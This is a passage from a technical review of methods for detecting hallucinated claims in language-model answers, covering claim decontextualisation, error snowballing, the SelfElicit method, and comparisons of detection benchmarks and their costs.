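Most of the checks described so far judge a claim separately from the answer it came from, which makes some claims ambiguous. Claim extraction replaces pronouns with nouns, but a name alone may not be enough to identify someone. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses an answer that credits Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Other people have that name, so a claim about "Ann Jansson" can look true because it is true of somebody else.

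A claim can also lose a condition. In an example from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), a claim about John's comments omits that he made them in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. The evidence then leads to a different verdict on the claim than on the original sentence.

Reasoning that runs across sentences is harder still to preserve. Splitting the gliclazide answer removed its faulty inference about meals. *VeriFact* (2025) reports that the usual extraction methods work on simply structured texts such as biographies but often miss facts that span several sentences. Self-checking is also generally harder for long answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that two Llama models detected their own errors moderately well on trivia questions, but their AUROC on long texts was only 0.58 to 0.68.

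### Rewriting claims to stand alone

One remedy is to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself, which researchers call decontextualisation. Gunjal and Durrett require the rewritten claim to keep the meaning it had in the original answer and to add as little as possible. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" meets both requirements. Adding her date of birth and club would break the second, because a document that supports the medal claim might not mention either. Extra details are also a problem for a checker without retrieval. It gives one verdict on the whole claim, so each added detail is another fact the model must have learned.

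Their method uses two prompts to GPT-4. The first has the model check whether it has information about several people or things with the name in the claim and, if so, identify a detail that distinguishes them, such as a profession or birth year. The second has it add that detail to the claim. This also depends on parametric knowledge, since a model with information about only one Ann Jansson won't flag the name as ambiguous.

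Gunjal and Durrett also tested how often rewriting adds too much. They took claims from ChatGPT answers and looked for rewrites that added a second fact, as when "The album was released in 2018" became a claim that a particular compilation album came out in 2018. For each one, an LLM wrote an article that supported the original claim but not the added fact. With a simple rewriting prompt, 13.4% of all claims went from supported to unsupported. With the more restrictive prompt from SAFE, 3.9% did. The researchers read these cases and judged that the rewrite had added too much in 72.5% of them for the simple prompt and 43.8% for the SAFE prompt, or about 6% of all claims on average. If such cases were independent, an answer with 15 claims would have a 60% chance of containing at least one. The articles were designed to expose the problem, so these figures measure how many claims are vulnerable,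 not how many a checker would get wrong.

Splitting a sentence into claims removes information, and rewriting the claims to stand alone puts some of it back, which can change the result a great deal. In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) applied FActScore to the same biographies by 12 models with and without rewriting. The average share of supported claims was 33% with splitting alone and 46% when they also rewrote the claims. The higher figure isn't necessarily better, because a rewrite can add a wrong detail to a correct claim, or a well-known true detail that makes a doubtful claim easier to accept.

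Their own method gives the checker both the short claim and its rewritten form, and tells it to judge only the short one. This avoids the question of which part of a long claim the verdict refers to. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* proposes testing whether a claim needs more context by adding the missing context and seeing whether the fact-checking verdict changes.

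### When earlier errors become premises

Giving the checker the rest of the answer would supply the missing names, conditions and reasoning without any rewriting. It would also supply the answer's mistakes, and a mistake in the prompt can lead a model to make more. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) describes hallucination snowballing, in which a model that has committed to one error makes further false statements to stay consistent with it, including statements it can recognise as false. For example, when asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685). In a new session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

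Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. They expected models to be unable to work out the answers in a single step, but GPT-4 and ChatGPT opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 39.9% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6%. When the researchers asked separately about the false claims that the models had used to justify their wrong answers, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The test didn't measure how many true claims the models would also have rejected. Still, the results are a good reason to check claims apart from the text around them, and Chain-of-Verification hides the draft for the same reason.

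Newer work finds the pattern in ordinary long answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared how often a claim was unsupported after an unsupported claim and after a supported one. The first rate was 1.08 times the second for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 times for one with 8 billion. The paper presents this as larger models becoming less reliable, but the larger model made fewer errors in both situations. The rate after a supported claim fell from 74% for the smaller model to 29% for the larger one, which implies a fall from about 80% to 50% after an unsupported claim. The larger model's errors were more clustered. Some of the clustering may reflect obscure passages, where several facts in a row are hard.

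When errors cluster, an earlier error is a reason to doubt the next claim, but only if it has been flagged as an error. Otherwise, it can serve as a premise that makes the next claim look sound. Clustered errors are also harder to catch by sampling. In Chakrabarti's tests of four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on errors that directly followed another error than on the first error in a run.

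### ContextIO and HistoryIO

Liu and colleagues tested two simple ways to add context. Both use the same True, False or Not sure question as a direct check.

ContextIO puts the answer's earlier statements before the claim in the prompt. HistoryIO includes the earlier questions to the checker and its responses, so the prompt also contains the checker's verdict on each earlier statement and its reasons.

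Suppose the checker is judging the claim that food doesn't affect how gliclazide works, which comes after a false claim that patients can take the drug at any time of day. ContextIO includes the earlier claim in the prompt without marking it as false. HistoryIO also includes the checker's answer about that claim. If the checker answered "False" and explained that patients should take the drug with a meal, the prompt contains a warning and a relevant fact. But if it answered "True", the prompt contains the error and a verdict supporting it. HistoryIO's accuracy therefore depends more than ContextIO's on whether the early verdicts are correct.

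### How SelfElicit works

SelfElicit, a method from Liu and colleagues, keeps the checker's explanations but leaves out the statements that prompted them. It stores the explanations as notes in a knowledge hypergraph, a graph in which a link can join any number of items instead of just two. The items are the named entities in the answer, such as drugs and diseases, and each link is a one-sentence note about the entities it joins. The graph starts with all the entities and no notes.

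The method then takes the claims in order and repeats five steps for each:

1. **Retrieve.** It finds the entities that the claim mentions by matching text, and fetches earlier notes about them.
2. **Score.** It puts those notes before the claim and asks the usual true-or-false question to get a hallucination score.
3. **Explain.** The model gives reasons for its verdict. Hand-written rules drop sentences that contain certain words, in order to keep the factual ones.
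4. **Resolve.** If a new note has exactly the same entities as an old one, an LLM compares them. If they mean the same, the new note replaces the old. If they cover different matters, both stay. If they contradict each other, the model picks the one it thinks is more accurate.
5. **Store.** The remaining notes go into the graph for later claims.

Retrieval works on combinations of entities. Write $V_i$ for the entities in claim $i$, $V(e)$ for those in note $e$, and $E_{i-1}$ for the notes stored so far. The context for the claim is

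$$C_i = \{\, e \in E_{i-1} : V(e) = S \text{ for some } S \subseteq V_i,\ \alpha \le |S| \le \beta \,\}.$$

Liu and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, so the method looks up combinations of one to three entities. A claim that mentions gliclazide, insulin and blood glucose has three single entities, three pairs and one triple, and the method fetches any note whose entities exactly match one of these seven combinations. The paper's example note says that gliclazide lowers blood glucose by making pancreatic β-cells secrete insulin. This note has four entities, so no claim could retrieve it with these settings. Text matching would also treat "blood sugar" and "blood glucose" as unrelated.

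The paper's best example is a claim about lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a cholesterol particle in the blood that raises the risk of heart disease at high levels. According to the claim, "therefore" a fall from 800 to 600 may be considered normal to some extent, given "these lifestyle factors". Both phrases refer to text outside the claim. Given the claim alone, the model answered "True", and its explanation only restated the claim. When the prompt also included a note from an earlier check giving the normal range as 10 to 125 nanomoles per litre, the model answered "False" and pointed out that 800 is far above the range.

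The model already had the fact it needed, but it didn't recall the range and compare the numbers in one step. The earlier check had supplied the range, which left only the comparison. ContextIO might have made things worse here, because a related claim in the paper's diagram of the method is that an Lp(a) value of 800 is normal. SelfElicit would pass on what the model wrote about such a claim instead of the claim itself. But a wrong note could reverse a correct verdict just as easily. If the model had recalled an upper limit of 1,000, that note would have supported the answer "True".

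Step 4 is supposed to catch wrong notes. In the psoriasis example, the model wrongly rejected the claim that Dermovate and Daivonex treat the disease. Its explanation contradicted an existing note about the same three entities, and when the model had to choose between them, it kept the existing note, which was correct. This protects later claims, but the true claim keeps its high hallucination score because the method never rescores it. The retrieval rule should have put the correct note in the prompt when the model first checked the claim, but the published example shows the claim without it.

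The model rarely finds contradictions between its notes. On the English medical data, Qwen compared notes in 801 of 4,510 cases and had to choose between them in only 48. Its notes may be mostly consistent, or the entity rule may miss many conflicts. For example, the model would never compare a note about gliclazide and breakfast with one about gliclazide and meals.

### The study and its ablations

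Liu and colleagues used five datasets. Two contain answers from the healthcare platform, one in Chinese and one in English, two contain biographies (WikiBio and the FActScore set), and HaluEval2 covers education, finance and science. Medical experts labelled each medical answer as a whole. GPT-4 then marked which sentences were wrong, and those sentences were checked manually. The English medical set is a GPT-4 translation of the Chinese one, so the two medical results are not independent.

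The six checkers were Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters each), ChatGLM3 (6 billion), Llama 2 (7 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and GPT-4o mini. All are small or old by current standards, and only the English medical set had results from more than two of them. Every method ended with the same question, but judging by the paper's count of model calls, SelfElicit scores each extracted claim while the simpler methods score whole sentences.

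The ablations remove one part of SelfElicit at a time. These are averages of the published AUROCs for sentences and whole answers, over four datasets with two models each:

| Version | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| No context | 0.623 |
| Earlier statements in place of the model's explanations | 0.629 |
| All notes, without selecting relevant ones | 0.635 |
| No resolution of contradictions | 0.646 |
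| Full method | 0.664 |

Adding the earlier statements barely improved on having no context. Nearly all the benefit came from using the model's explanations, and most of that benefit depended on choosing relevant notes and resolving contradictions. Liu and colleagues read some of the outputs and report that irrelevant or contradictory notes distracted the model.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper's tables don't fully agree. For Llama 2 on HaluEval2, the full method has a sentence AUROC of 0.581 in the main results but 0.521 in the ablations, where the version without context has 0.513. The gain from context is therefore either 0.068 or 0.008. The version without context should also resemble a direct check. Their scores match to three decimal places on WikiBio and HaluEval2 but differ by up to 0.03 on the medical sets.

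A test of the retrieval settings raises a similar doubt. Liu and colleagues tried a looser rule that fetches any note containing one of the claim's combinations of entities. Allowing combinations of up to three entities can't add any notes, because a note that contains all three was already fetched for containing one. Yet sentence AUROC rose from 0.735 with single entities to 0.814 with combinations of up to three. Something other than the rule as described must have changed between those runs, and the 0.079 difference is larger than most of the gains in the ablation table.

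### Which context helped?

Liu and colleagues conclude that understanding the longer text helps detection, but their results for the two simple methods only partly support this. The table shows how far the average AUROC fell below SelfElicit's when Qwen1.5 was the checker.

| Dataset | Direct question | ContextIO | HistoryIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Chinese | −7.9% | −8.1% | −3.1% |
| Medical, English | −5.2% | −7.0% | −1.2% |
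| WikiBio | −7.5% | −10.6% | −7.3% |
| HaluEval2 | −8.0% | −16.2% | −3.4% |

ContextIO did worse than the direct question on all four datasets. The loss was smallest on the medical sets, where about 4% of sentences contain an error, and larger on HaluEval2 and WikiBio, where 46% and 76% do. False statements in the prompt misleading the checker could explain part of this pattern, but not all of it, because HaluEval2 had the biggest loss even though WikiBio has more errors. Liu and colleagues note that the sentences in HaluEval2 are less closely connected, so earlier ones provide less useful context. On WikiBio, the direct question was already close to guessing for single sentences, with an AUROC of 0.527, so there was less room for ContextIO to do worse.

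HistoryIO came out ahead of the direct question on all four. Changing the checker breaks this pattern. These are the results for the English medical set, with the AUROC for sentences first and for whole answers second:

| Checker | Direct question | ContextIO | HistoryIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 0.762 / 0.622 | 0.743 / 0.614 | 0.779 / 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.805 / 0.665 | 0.802 / 0.661 | 0.811 / 0.656 |
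| Llama 2 | 0.697 / 0.555 | 0.705 / 0.509 | 0.667 / 0.551 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.724 / 0.546 | 0.741 / 0.572 | 0.662 / 0.605 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.560 / 0.559 | 0.564 / 0.574 | 0.597 / 0.586 |

With Llama 3.1, HistoryIO lowered the sentence AUROC by 0.062 and ContextIO raised it slightly. The test set has only about 240 false sentences, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little, but a drop of 0.062 is harder to dismiss. Oddly, the same model got better at ranking whole answers with HistoryIO. A possible explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that Llama 3.1 tends to repeat its earlier verdicts. That would make sentences within an answer harder to tell apart while still separating good answers from bad ones.

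The paper also reports that Qwen2.5 caught 135 of the 200 faulty answers in this set with the direct question, 114 with ContextIO, 87 with HistoryIO and 176 with SelfElicit. The two methods that add simple context caught the fewest, but these counts are hard to reconcile with the AUROCs. HistoryIO also flagged 415 of the 612 correct answers. If the false alarms refer to whole answers, as the caught errors do, HistoryIO's AUROC can be at most 0.62, but the paper reports 0.656.

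In both the main results and the ablations, earlier statements alone help little, and with Qwen1.5 they make detection worse. The model's own comments on those statements are more useful, at least for some checkers. The comments can flag a false statement or add a fact that wasn't in the answer, such as a normal range. HistoryIO carries every comment forward, while SelfElicit passes on a selection.

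Context looks more useful for longer answers. Liu and colleagues compared the methods with Qwen1.5 on medical answers, raising the minimum length from five sentences to ten, one sentence at a time. They report that methods without context fell further behind ContextIO and HistoryIO as the minimum rose. This fits ContextIO's lower average if it does worse mainly on short answers, which offer little context. But each group includes all the answers in the next, so the comparisons are not independent and the steady trend is weaker evidence than it seems. The medical answers also contain few errors, and a long answer with many errors would give the checker many more false premises.

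### How easily false or irrelevant context sways a model

Changing the context on purpose gives a cleaner test of its effect. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) first had seven models judge each claim from memory several times. They then gave each model false evidence for claims it had judged correctly and accurate evidence for claims it had got wrong. The table covers claims on which a model had given the same verdict every time.

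| Checker | Kept a correct verdict despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict given accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7% | 40.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.6% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 29.8% |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0% | 30.8% |

Llama 3 8B abandoned 70% of its consistent, correct verdicts when it read false evidence, but accurate evidence corrected only 31% of its consistent errors. Even Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the seven models from memory at 88%, abandoned about half of its consistent, correct verdicts. In a separate comparison of Llama 3 models, the largest, with 70 billion parameters, was much better than the smaller ones at balancing keeping correct verdicts with correcting errors. This test is probably harsher than a few mistaken sentences earlier in an answer,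 because an LLM wrote the false passages specifically to contradict the accurate evidence, and the models received them as evidence.

It may also matter whether the error is in the model's own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct their own errors but correct the same errors when they come from an outside source. The gap averaged 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of it. This gap could put HistoryIO at a disadvantage, because it shows the checker its own earlier verdicts.

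Models do worse when the conversation contains repeated mistakes. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into conversations, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. Performance fell by 38% on maths and 40% on coding for strong models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across their experiments, going from one repeated mistake to five lowered performance by at least another 14%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that in long tasks, models made more mistakes after seeing their own past ones, and that this was just as true of larger models. None of these tasks is fact-checking, but HistoryIO creates the same conditions whenever the checker gets several verdicts wrong in a row.

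Marking errors may help with factual questions in particular. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models wrong draft solutions to difficult problems. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, one unmarked wrong draft cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 71% to 41%. When the prompt stated that the draft was wrong, accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks, but not on MMLU. MMLU is multiple-choice, so ruling out one option makes the question easier, but a true-or-false check has even fewer options. The MMLU result supports the idea that HistoryIO's verdicts can undo some of the harm caused by ContextIO's unmarked errors, as long as the verdicts are right. The strongest models, which were tested only on competition maths, lost much less accuracy. With one wrong draft, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on one set and hardly changed on another.

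True but irrelevant text can make a checker less accurate. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) placed correct evidence inside unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. On a set of climate claims, Qwen2.5-7B judged 75% correctly with no context and 79% with the evidence alone. With the evidence four-fifths of the way through the llama text, its accuracy fell to 44% when the prompt had about 2,000 tokens and 33% when it had about 16,000. Evidence at the beginning or end of the prompt generally worked better than evidence in the middle. The accuracy of the larger, newer Qwen3-32B varied much less and, on average, stayed above its no-context score wherever the evidence appeared.

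Most answers are shorter than those prompts, and their earlier sentences are usually more relevant than an article about llamas. But the result helps explain why SelfElicit did worse when it used all its notes. It also helps explain why a checker with a weak model should get a few relevant notes close to the claim instead of everything that came before it.

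## Which methods detect best, and what do they cost?

No family of methods performs best in every study. With small models, asking directly whether a statement is true often works about as well as longer procedures and takes far less compute. But the ranking changes with the model doing the checking, and in one benchmark a much larger model without web search beat small models that had it.

### Direct questions against longer procedures

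Liu and colleagues ran most of the methods described so far on the same answers and measured the resources each one used. The table gives the AUROC for sentences, then for whole answers. The resource figures are for Qwen1.5 on the Chinese medical set.

| Method | Chinese medical, Qwen1.5 | English medical, Qwen1.5 | English medical, GPT-4o mini | Model calls | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
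| Direct question | 0.771 / 0.598 | 0.762 / 0.622 | 0.560 / 0.559 | 7,552 | 0.39 million |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.638 / 0.571 | 0.596 / 0.570 | 0.686 / 0.661 | 7,552 | 0.93 million |
| Fact-and-Reflection | 0.763 / 0.613 | 0.763 / 0.630 | 0.520 / 0.521 | 14,104 | 2.31 million |
| Chain-of-Verification | 0.597 / 0.548 | 0.500 / 0.498 | 0.703 / 0.658 | 36,852 | 1.83 million |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.682 / 0.623 | 0.623 / 0.603 | 130,912 | 13.71 million |
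| ChatProtect | 0.512 / 0.517 | 0.505 / 0.505 | 0.512 / 0.505 | 138,758 | 5.70 million |
| SelfElicit | 0.810 / 0.671 | 0.803 / 0.656 | 0.682 / 0.668 | 12,452 | 1.02 million |

With Qwen1.5, only SelfElicit clearly beat the direct question. Fact-and-Reflection roughly matched it but generated six times as many tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that multi-step procedures accumulate mistakes, such as a verification question that leaves out the disputed detail.

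The results for GPT-4o mini don't fit that conclusion. Chain-of-thought and Chain-of-Verification both beat the direct question by at least 0.099, and Chain-of-Verification had the best sentence score, ahead of SelfElicit. This may be because GPT-4o mini's immediate verdicts are so confident that most claims get nearly the same score, which makes them hard to rank. The model may also be better than the small models at writing useful questions and answering them. For Llama 3.1, reasoning lowered AUROC for sentences from 0.724 to 0.666 but raised it for whole answers from 0.546 to 0.626.

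The direct question generated about 52 tokens per call, but only the first token affects the score, so stopping there would cut its total output to about 7,500 tokens. SelfCheckGPT generated 35 times as many tokens as the direct question, but its reported number of calls is about three times what the described method requires. Five new answers per question and five comparisons per sentence would take about 43,000 calls on this dataset. On the WikiBio biographies, the same calculation gives exactly the reported 10,730 calls, which is 5.6 times as many as the direct question needed. The token counts also exclude input text, which is considerable for a method that puts a whole new answer into every comparison.

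Detection rates differed most for dangerous errors. A clinical expert rated 50 of the 200 faulty answers in the English medical set as high-risk, for example because they were wrong about side effects or how long to take a drug. With Qwen2.5 as the checker, SelfElicit caught 43 of these, the direct question 24, chain-of-thought 20 and Chain-of-Verification 13. ChatProtect caught 38 but raised 584 false alarms, the most of any method, compared with 351 for SelfElicit.

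### What the shared final question does to the results

Every method in this study ended with the same true-or-false question, so the differences between them can't come from different scoring rules. But some methods depend on their own scoring rule. SelfCheckGPT normally scores a sentence without asking a model whether it is true, so the model's prior belief matters less. ChatProtect was designed only to detect contradictions, so a final question about whether the original statement is true goes beyond its purpose.

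Some scores suggest that a procedure failed completely. On the Chinese medical set, SelfCheckGPT has an AUROC of exactly 0.500 for both sentences and whole answers, and its F1 scores match those of a checker that flags everything, as happens when every item gets the same score. With the same checker, SelfCheckGPT reached 0.682 and 0.623 on the English translation of the same answers, so a fault in the prompt or output format is a more likely explanation than a lack of medical knowledge. Chain-of-Verification shows the opposite pattern, with 0.597 in Chinese and 0.500 in English.

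The settings raise another doubt about the SelfCheckGPT results. Liu and colleagues describe its five new answers as random, but they also say that all models generated text at a temperature of 0, which would make the five answers identical. The new answers also came from the checker, while the original method samples the model that wrote the text. On WikiBio, where GPT-3 wrote the biographies, SelfCheckGPT's sentence AUROC with Qwen1.5 was only 0.539. It did much better on the same biographies when other researchers used SelfCheckGPT's own scoring rule.

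The study is therefore good evidence that a direct question is a strong, low-compute baseline for small models, though it does little to show that resampling doesn't work.

### Checking claims without their context

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods on nine datasets containing about 52,700 claims, using Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini as checkers. Some claims follow simple templates, such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland", some come from long answers by language models, and some are real-world claims that professional fact-checkers investigated. The researchers removed claims that didn't make sense alone, such as "He rose to international fame". They didn't test resampling because it needs the original question, and a claim from an unknown source may not have one.

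The AUROCs are percentages, averaged over the nine datasets and three checkers. The times are for Ministral on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Method | Trained detector? | Average AUROC | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability | No | 61.9 | 0.56 s |
| Perplexity | No | 67.5 | 0.03 s |
| Sequence probability | No | 68.8 | 0.03 s |
| Brief reasoning, then a stated verdict | No | 72.0 | 0.25 s |
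| SAPLMA | Yes | 68.0 | 0.03 s |
| INTRA | Yes | 73.3 | 0.06 s |
| Reasoning and verdict, with web search | No | 77.5 | 0.95 s |
| GPT-4.1, without search | No | 84.0 | – |

Claim-conditioned probability has a low average mostly because it scored 48.6 with Phi-4-mini. With the other two checkers it scored 69.8 and 67.1, close to sequence probability.

The paper calls the fourth method a verbalised score, but the prompt doesn't ask for a number. It gives ten examples and asks for a one- or two-sentence explanation followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE". If each verdict counts as 0 or 1, the AUROC is the average of the share of false claims rejected and the share of true claims accepted. For example, a checker that rejects 64% of the false claims and accepts 80% of the true ones would score 72. This scoring ignores degrees of doubt, so 72.0 is a good result for such a coarse score.

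INTRA, the researchers' own method, reads the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. It first combines the hidden states of a claim's tokens into one list per layer, giving more weight to tokens that proved informative in training. A simple classifier then turns each layer's list into a probability $p_l$ that the claim is true. The last step puts the probabilities from different layers on a common scale, written $q$, and adds them up with learned weights:

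$$s = b + \sum_l \beta_l\, q(p_l).$$

INTRA uses layers 11 to 22 of Llama's 32 layers. These gave an average AUROC of 77.7, compared with 74.4 for layer 16 alone, 65.3 for the earliest layers and 68.0 for the last ones. Evidence about truth therefore seems to be spread across the middle layers.

INTRA's average lead over the stated verdict depends on including PopQA, the dataset that supplied its training examples. The researchers trained INTRA on one part of PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity, and used another part as one of the nine test sets. The two parts share no entities or question templates, but they contain the same kind of claim. Without PopQA, the published results average 71.7 for INTRA and 72.6 for the stated verdict. A user with no labelled examples therefore loses little by asking the model for its verdict, apart from the extra time.

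Search also helped much more on some datasets than on others. On four sets of mostly simple statements about cities, companies and general knowledge, it raised no checker's AUROC by more than one point. It added 11 to 19 points on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, and 16 to 22 on X-Fact, a set of claims in 25 languages. The small models with search scored about 73 on X-Fact, compared with 62.8 for GPT-4.1 without search, although GPT-4.1 did much better on average.

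### Rare subjects and other languages

PopQA records how many page views each subject has on Wikipedia, so Vazhentsev and colleagues could compare famous subjects with obscure ones. Sequence probability worked better on more popular subjects, and both it and perplexity failed on the rarest. A model gives an obscure name a low probability whatever the sentence says about it, so true and false claims about that subject can both get low probabilities. Asking the model for a verdict had its largest advantage on the rarest subjects and lost it as popularity increased. INTRA did best in every popularity group, though it was trained for this dataset.

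Language affected stated verdicts much more. The models refused, or did something similar, on up to 58% of non-English inputs, leaving nothing to rank. On X-Fact, the stated verdict scored 51.9 with Llama, 57 with Ministral and 51 with Phi, so Llama and Phi were close to guessing.

Only five languages had enough claims for a separate comparison. Claim-conditioned probability did best in Indonesian and Romanian, INTRA in Georgian, perplexity in Tamil and sequence probability in Portuguese. The best method in each language beat the average of the others by 0.04 to 0.10. This isn't strong evidence for choosing a different method for each language, because the best of several noisy scores will usually be noticeably above their average.

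Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet benchmark gives similar results on Belebele, a multilingual reading test. Self-evaluation, which scores an answer by one minus P(True), had an AUROC between 50 and 54 for three models and 63 for the fourth. Perplexity scored between 60 and 79. The test supplies a passage to read, so a lack of factual knowledge can't fully explain the low self-evaluation scores. Small models seem to have particular difficulty judging answers in other languages, so a system for non-English users should be tested in their languages before anyone relies on it.

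### Why reasoning looks harmful in one study and useful in the other

The two studies seem to disagree about reasoning because they compare it with different things. Liu and colleagues compare it with a direct true-or-false question. The 18 methods in the benchmark by Vazhentsev and colleagues don't include such a question scored by the probability of the verdict. Their result shows that asking a model to explain and decide works better than measuring how likely the claim's words are, but not that the explanation helped.

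The prompts differ too. Besides its ten examples and short explanation, the prompt from Vazhentsev and colleagues includes a rule that a small error in a date or number makes a claim false. This rule sets how strict the model should be and leaves little room for digression. The chain-of-thought prompt in the other study is an instruction to reason step by step, with no mention of worked examples.

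The available answers may also matter. A model limited to "TRUE" and "FALSE" must pick one even when its reasoning is inconclusive. Liu and colleagues also offer "Not sure", so reasoning that moves a model from "False" to "Not sure" about a false claim lowers the claim's score, even though the model hasn't switched to "True".

Finally, the filtered claims in one study name their subject and make sense on their own, while the other study uses sentences taken from long answers. A sentence that begins "This is mainly because" is easier for a model to misunderstand, and a long chain of reasoning can build on that mistake.

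Testing the direct question and the ten-example prompt on the same claims would resolve much of this uncertainty. The GPT-4o mini results are the best evidence in these two studies that reasoning can improve a model's judgment of a claim from memory, but they come from a single dataset.

### Two broader benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets. They generated each model's answers once and used the same answers for every detector. The table gives average AUROCs on eight sets of questions. The resampling methods used five extra answers.

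| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 71.6 | 68.5 | 76.9 | 73.9 |
| Stated confidence from 0 to 1 | 68.5 | 63.0 | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| Perplexity | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference-model version | 73.7 | 69.8 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 62.5 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| SAPLMA (trained) | 81.0 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |

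Among the methods that need no training, perplexity worked best for the Llama models and self-evaluation for the Qwen3 models. Neither requires generating extra answers. Resampling offered little benefit on these questions. Li and colleagues found it more competitive on reasoning and code, but it still consistently required more computation.

Semantic entropy did much worse here than in Farquhar and colleagues' original experiments, where it averaged 79. They drew ten samples instead of five and used different models. The questions also differ, since two of the eight sets here are multiple-choice and four supply a text to answer from. On those four, a wrong answer may come from misreading the text, so the results are less informative about checking facts from memory.

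SAPLMA's lead needs a similar qualification. Li and colleagues set aside 60% of each dataset for training, so a trained detector could learn from the same kind of question it was tested on. In the benchmark by Vazhentsev and colleagues, SAPLMA scored 88.6 with Llama on PopQA, where it had trained on similar questions, but averaged only about 68 on the other eight datasets. Probes are an excellent choice if you have labelled data that resembles the real task, but a much less certain one otherwise.

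*HalluScan* compared six methods on 600 answers from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). Its abstract ranks an entailment method first, with an AUROC of 0.88, but its results section reports only 0.584 for that method, below self-evaluation (0.688) and self-consistency (0.638). The entailment method compares each claim with the best-matching passage in the model's input, so it uses reference text whenever a question comes with any. Even an AUROC of 0.88 wouldn't have shown that the method can check facts without that text.

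The other figures are also hard to use. The main AUROCs pool three datasets with error rates of 93%, 74% and 2.5%. A score based only on which dataset an answer came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.91, well above every method tested. The author also reversed the scores of three methods after finding that they pointed the wrong way. One of these, which looks up evidence, ended with an AUROC of 0.454. Reversing scores turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$, so this method would have had 0.546 without the reversal.

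### How much do evidence and a larger checker add?

Real-world claims are the hardest test for a checker without retrieval. In *ClaimCheck*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) describe a system that searches the web, summarises what it finds and gives a verdict. They tested it on 500 AVeriTeC claims against models that had no evidence.

| Checker | No evidence | With web evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46.8% | 70.4% |
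| GPT-4o | 53.2% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | 76.4% (ClaimCheck) |

The gap is more than 20 points for each model. It is probably inflated for the two GPT models, because their search tool could find articles published after the claim, including the fact-checks that supplied the correct verdicts. ClaimCheck used only documents published before the claim.

Without evidence, all three models did worse than a checker that calls every claim refuted, which would be right 61.0% of the time. This is partly because the dataset has labels besides "Supported" and "Refuted". It labels 14.6% of the claims as having conflicting or insufficient evidence, which a model can hardly predict without seeing that evidence. When Vazhentsev and colleagues kept only the supported and refuted claims from the same dataset, GPT-4.1 reached an AUROC of 76.7 from memory, though the small models reached only 53 to 63.

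ClaimCheck's gain depended on the model's thinking as well as on search. On a sample of 100 claims, the system was right 75% of the time when Qwen3-4B could think before each step, and 54% when it couldn't. The lower figure is barely above the model's score with no evidence. A sample this small leaves a wide margin of error, but a 21-point difference is too large to dismiss. The full system took 66 seconds per claim on an H100, a faster processor than the one Vazhentsev and colleagues used. Their simpler search, which used five short excerpts, took about one second.

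A larger model made little difference once ClaimCheck had found evidence. Putta and colleagues report 76.0% on the 100-claim sample with a 32-billion-parameter model and 75% with a 4-billion one. Without evidence, size should matter more, because a larger model can store more facts. Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen1.5 models from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters, using the direct question, chain-of-thought, Fact-and-Reflection and SelfElicit. Detection generally improved with size, apart from a dip at 4 billion, but the computation required rose almost in proportion. They considered 7 and 14 billion the best compromise.

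Using GPT-4.1 improved detection more than most changes of method did. It averaged 84.0, which was 12 points higher than the small models' stated verdicts. The gap was about 20 points on claims about popular Wikipedia subjects, but at most four on simple statements about cities, because the small models already scored 96 or more on those. In OpenHalDet, by contrast, self-evaluation on questions was slightly worse for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model than for the 8-billion one. But each model judged its own answers, so the larger one had different errors to detect, probably with fewer easy ones.

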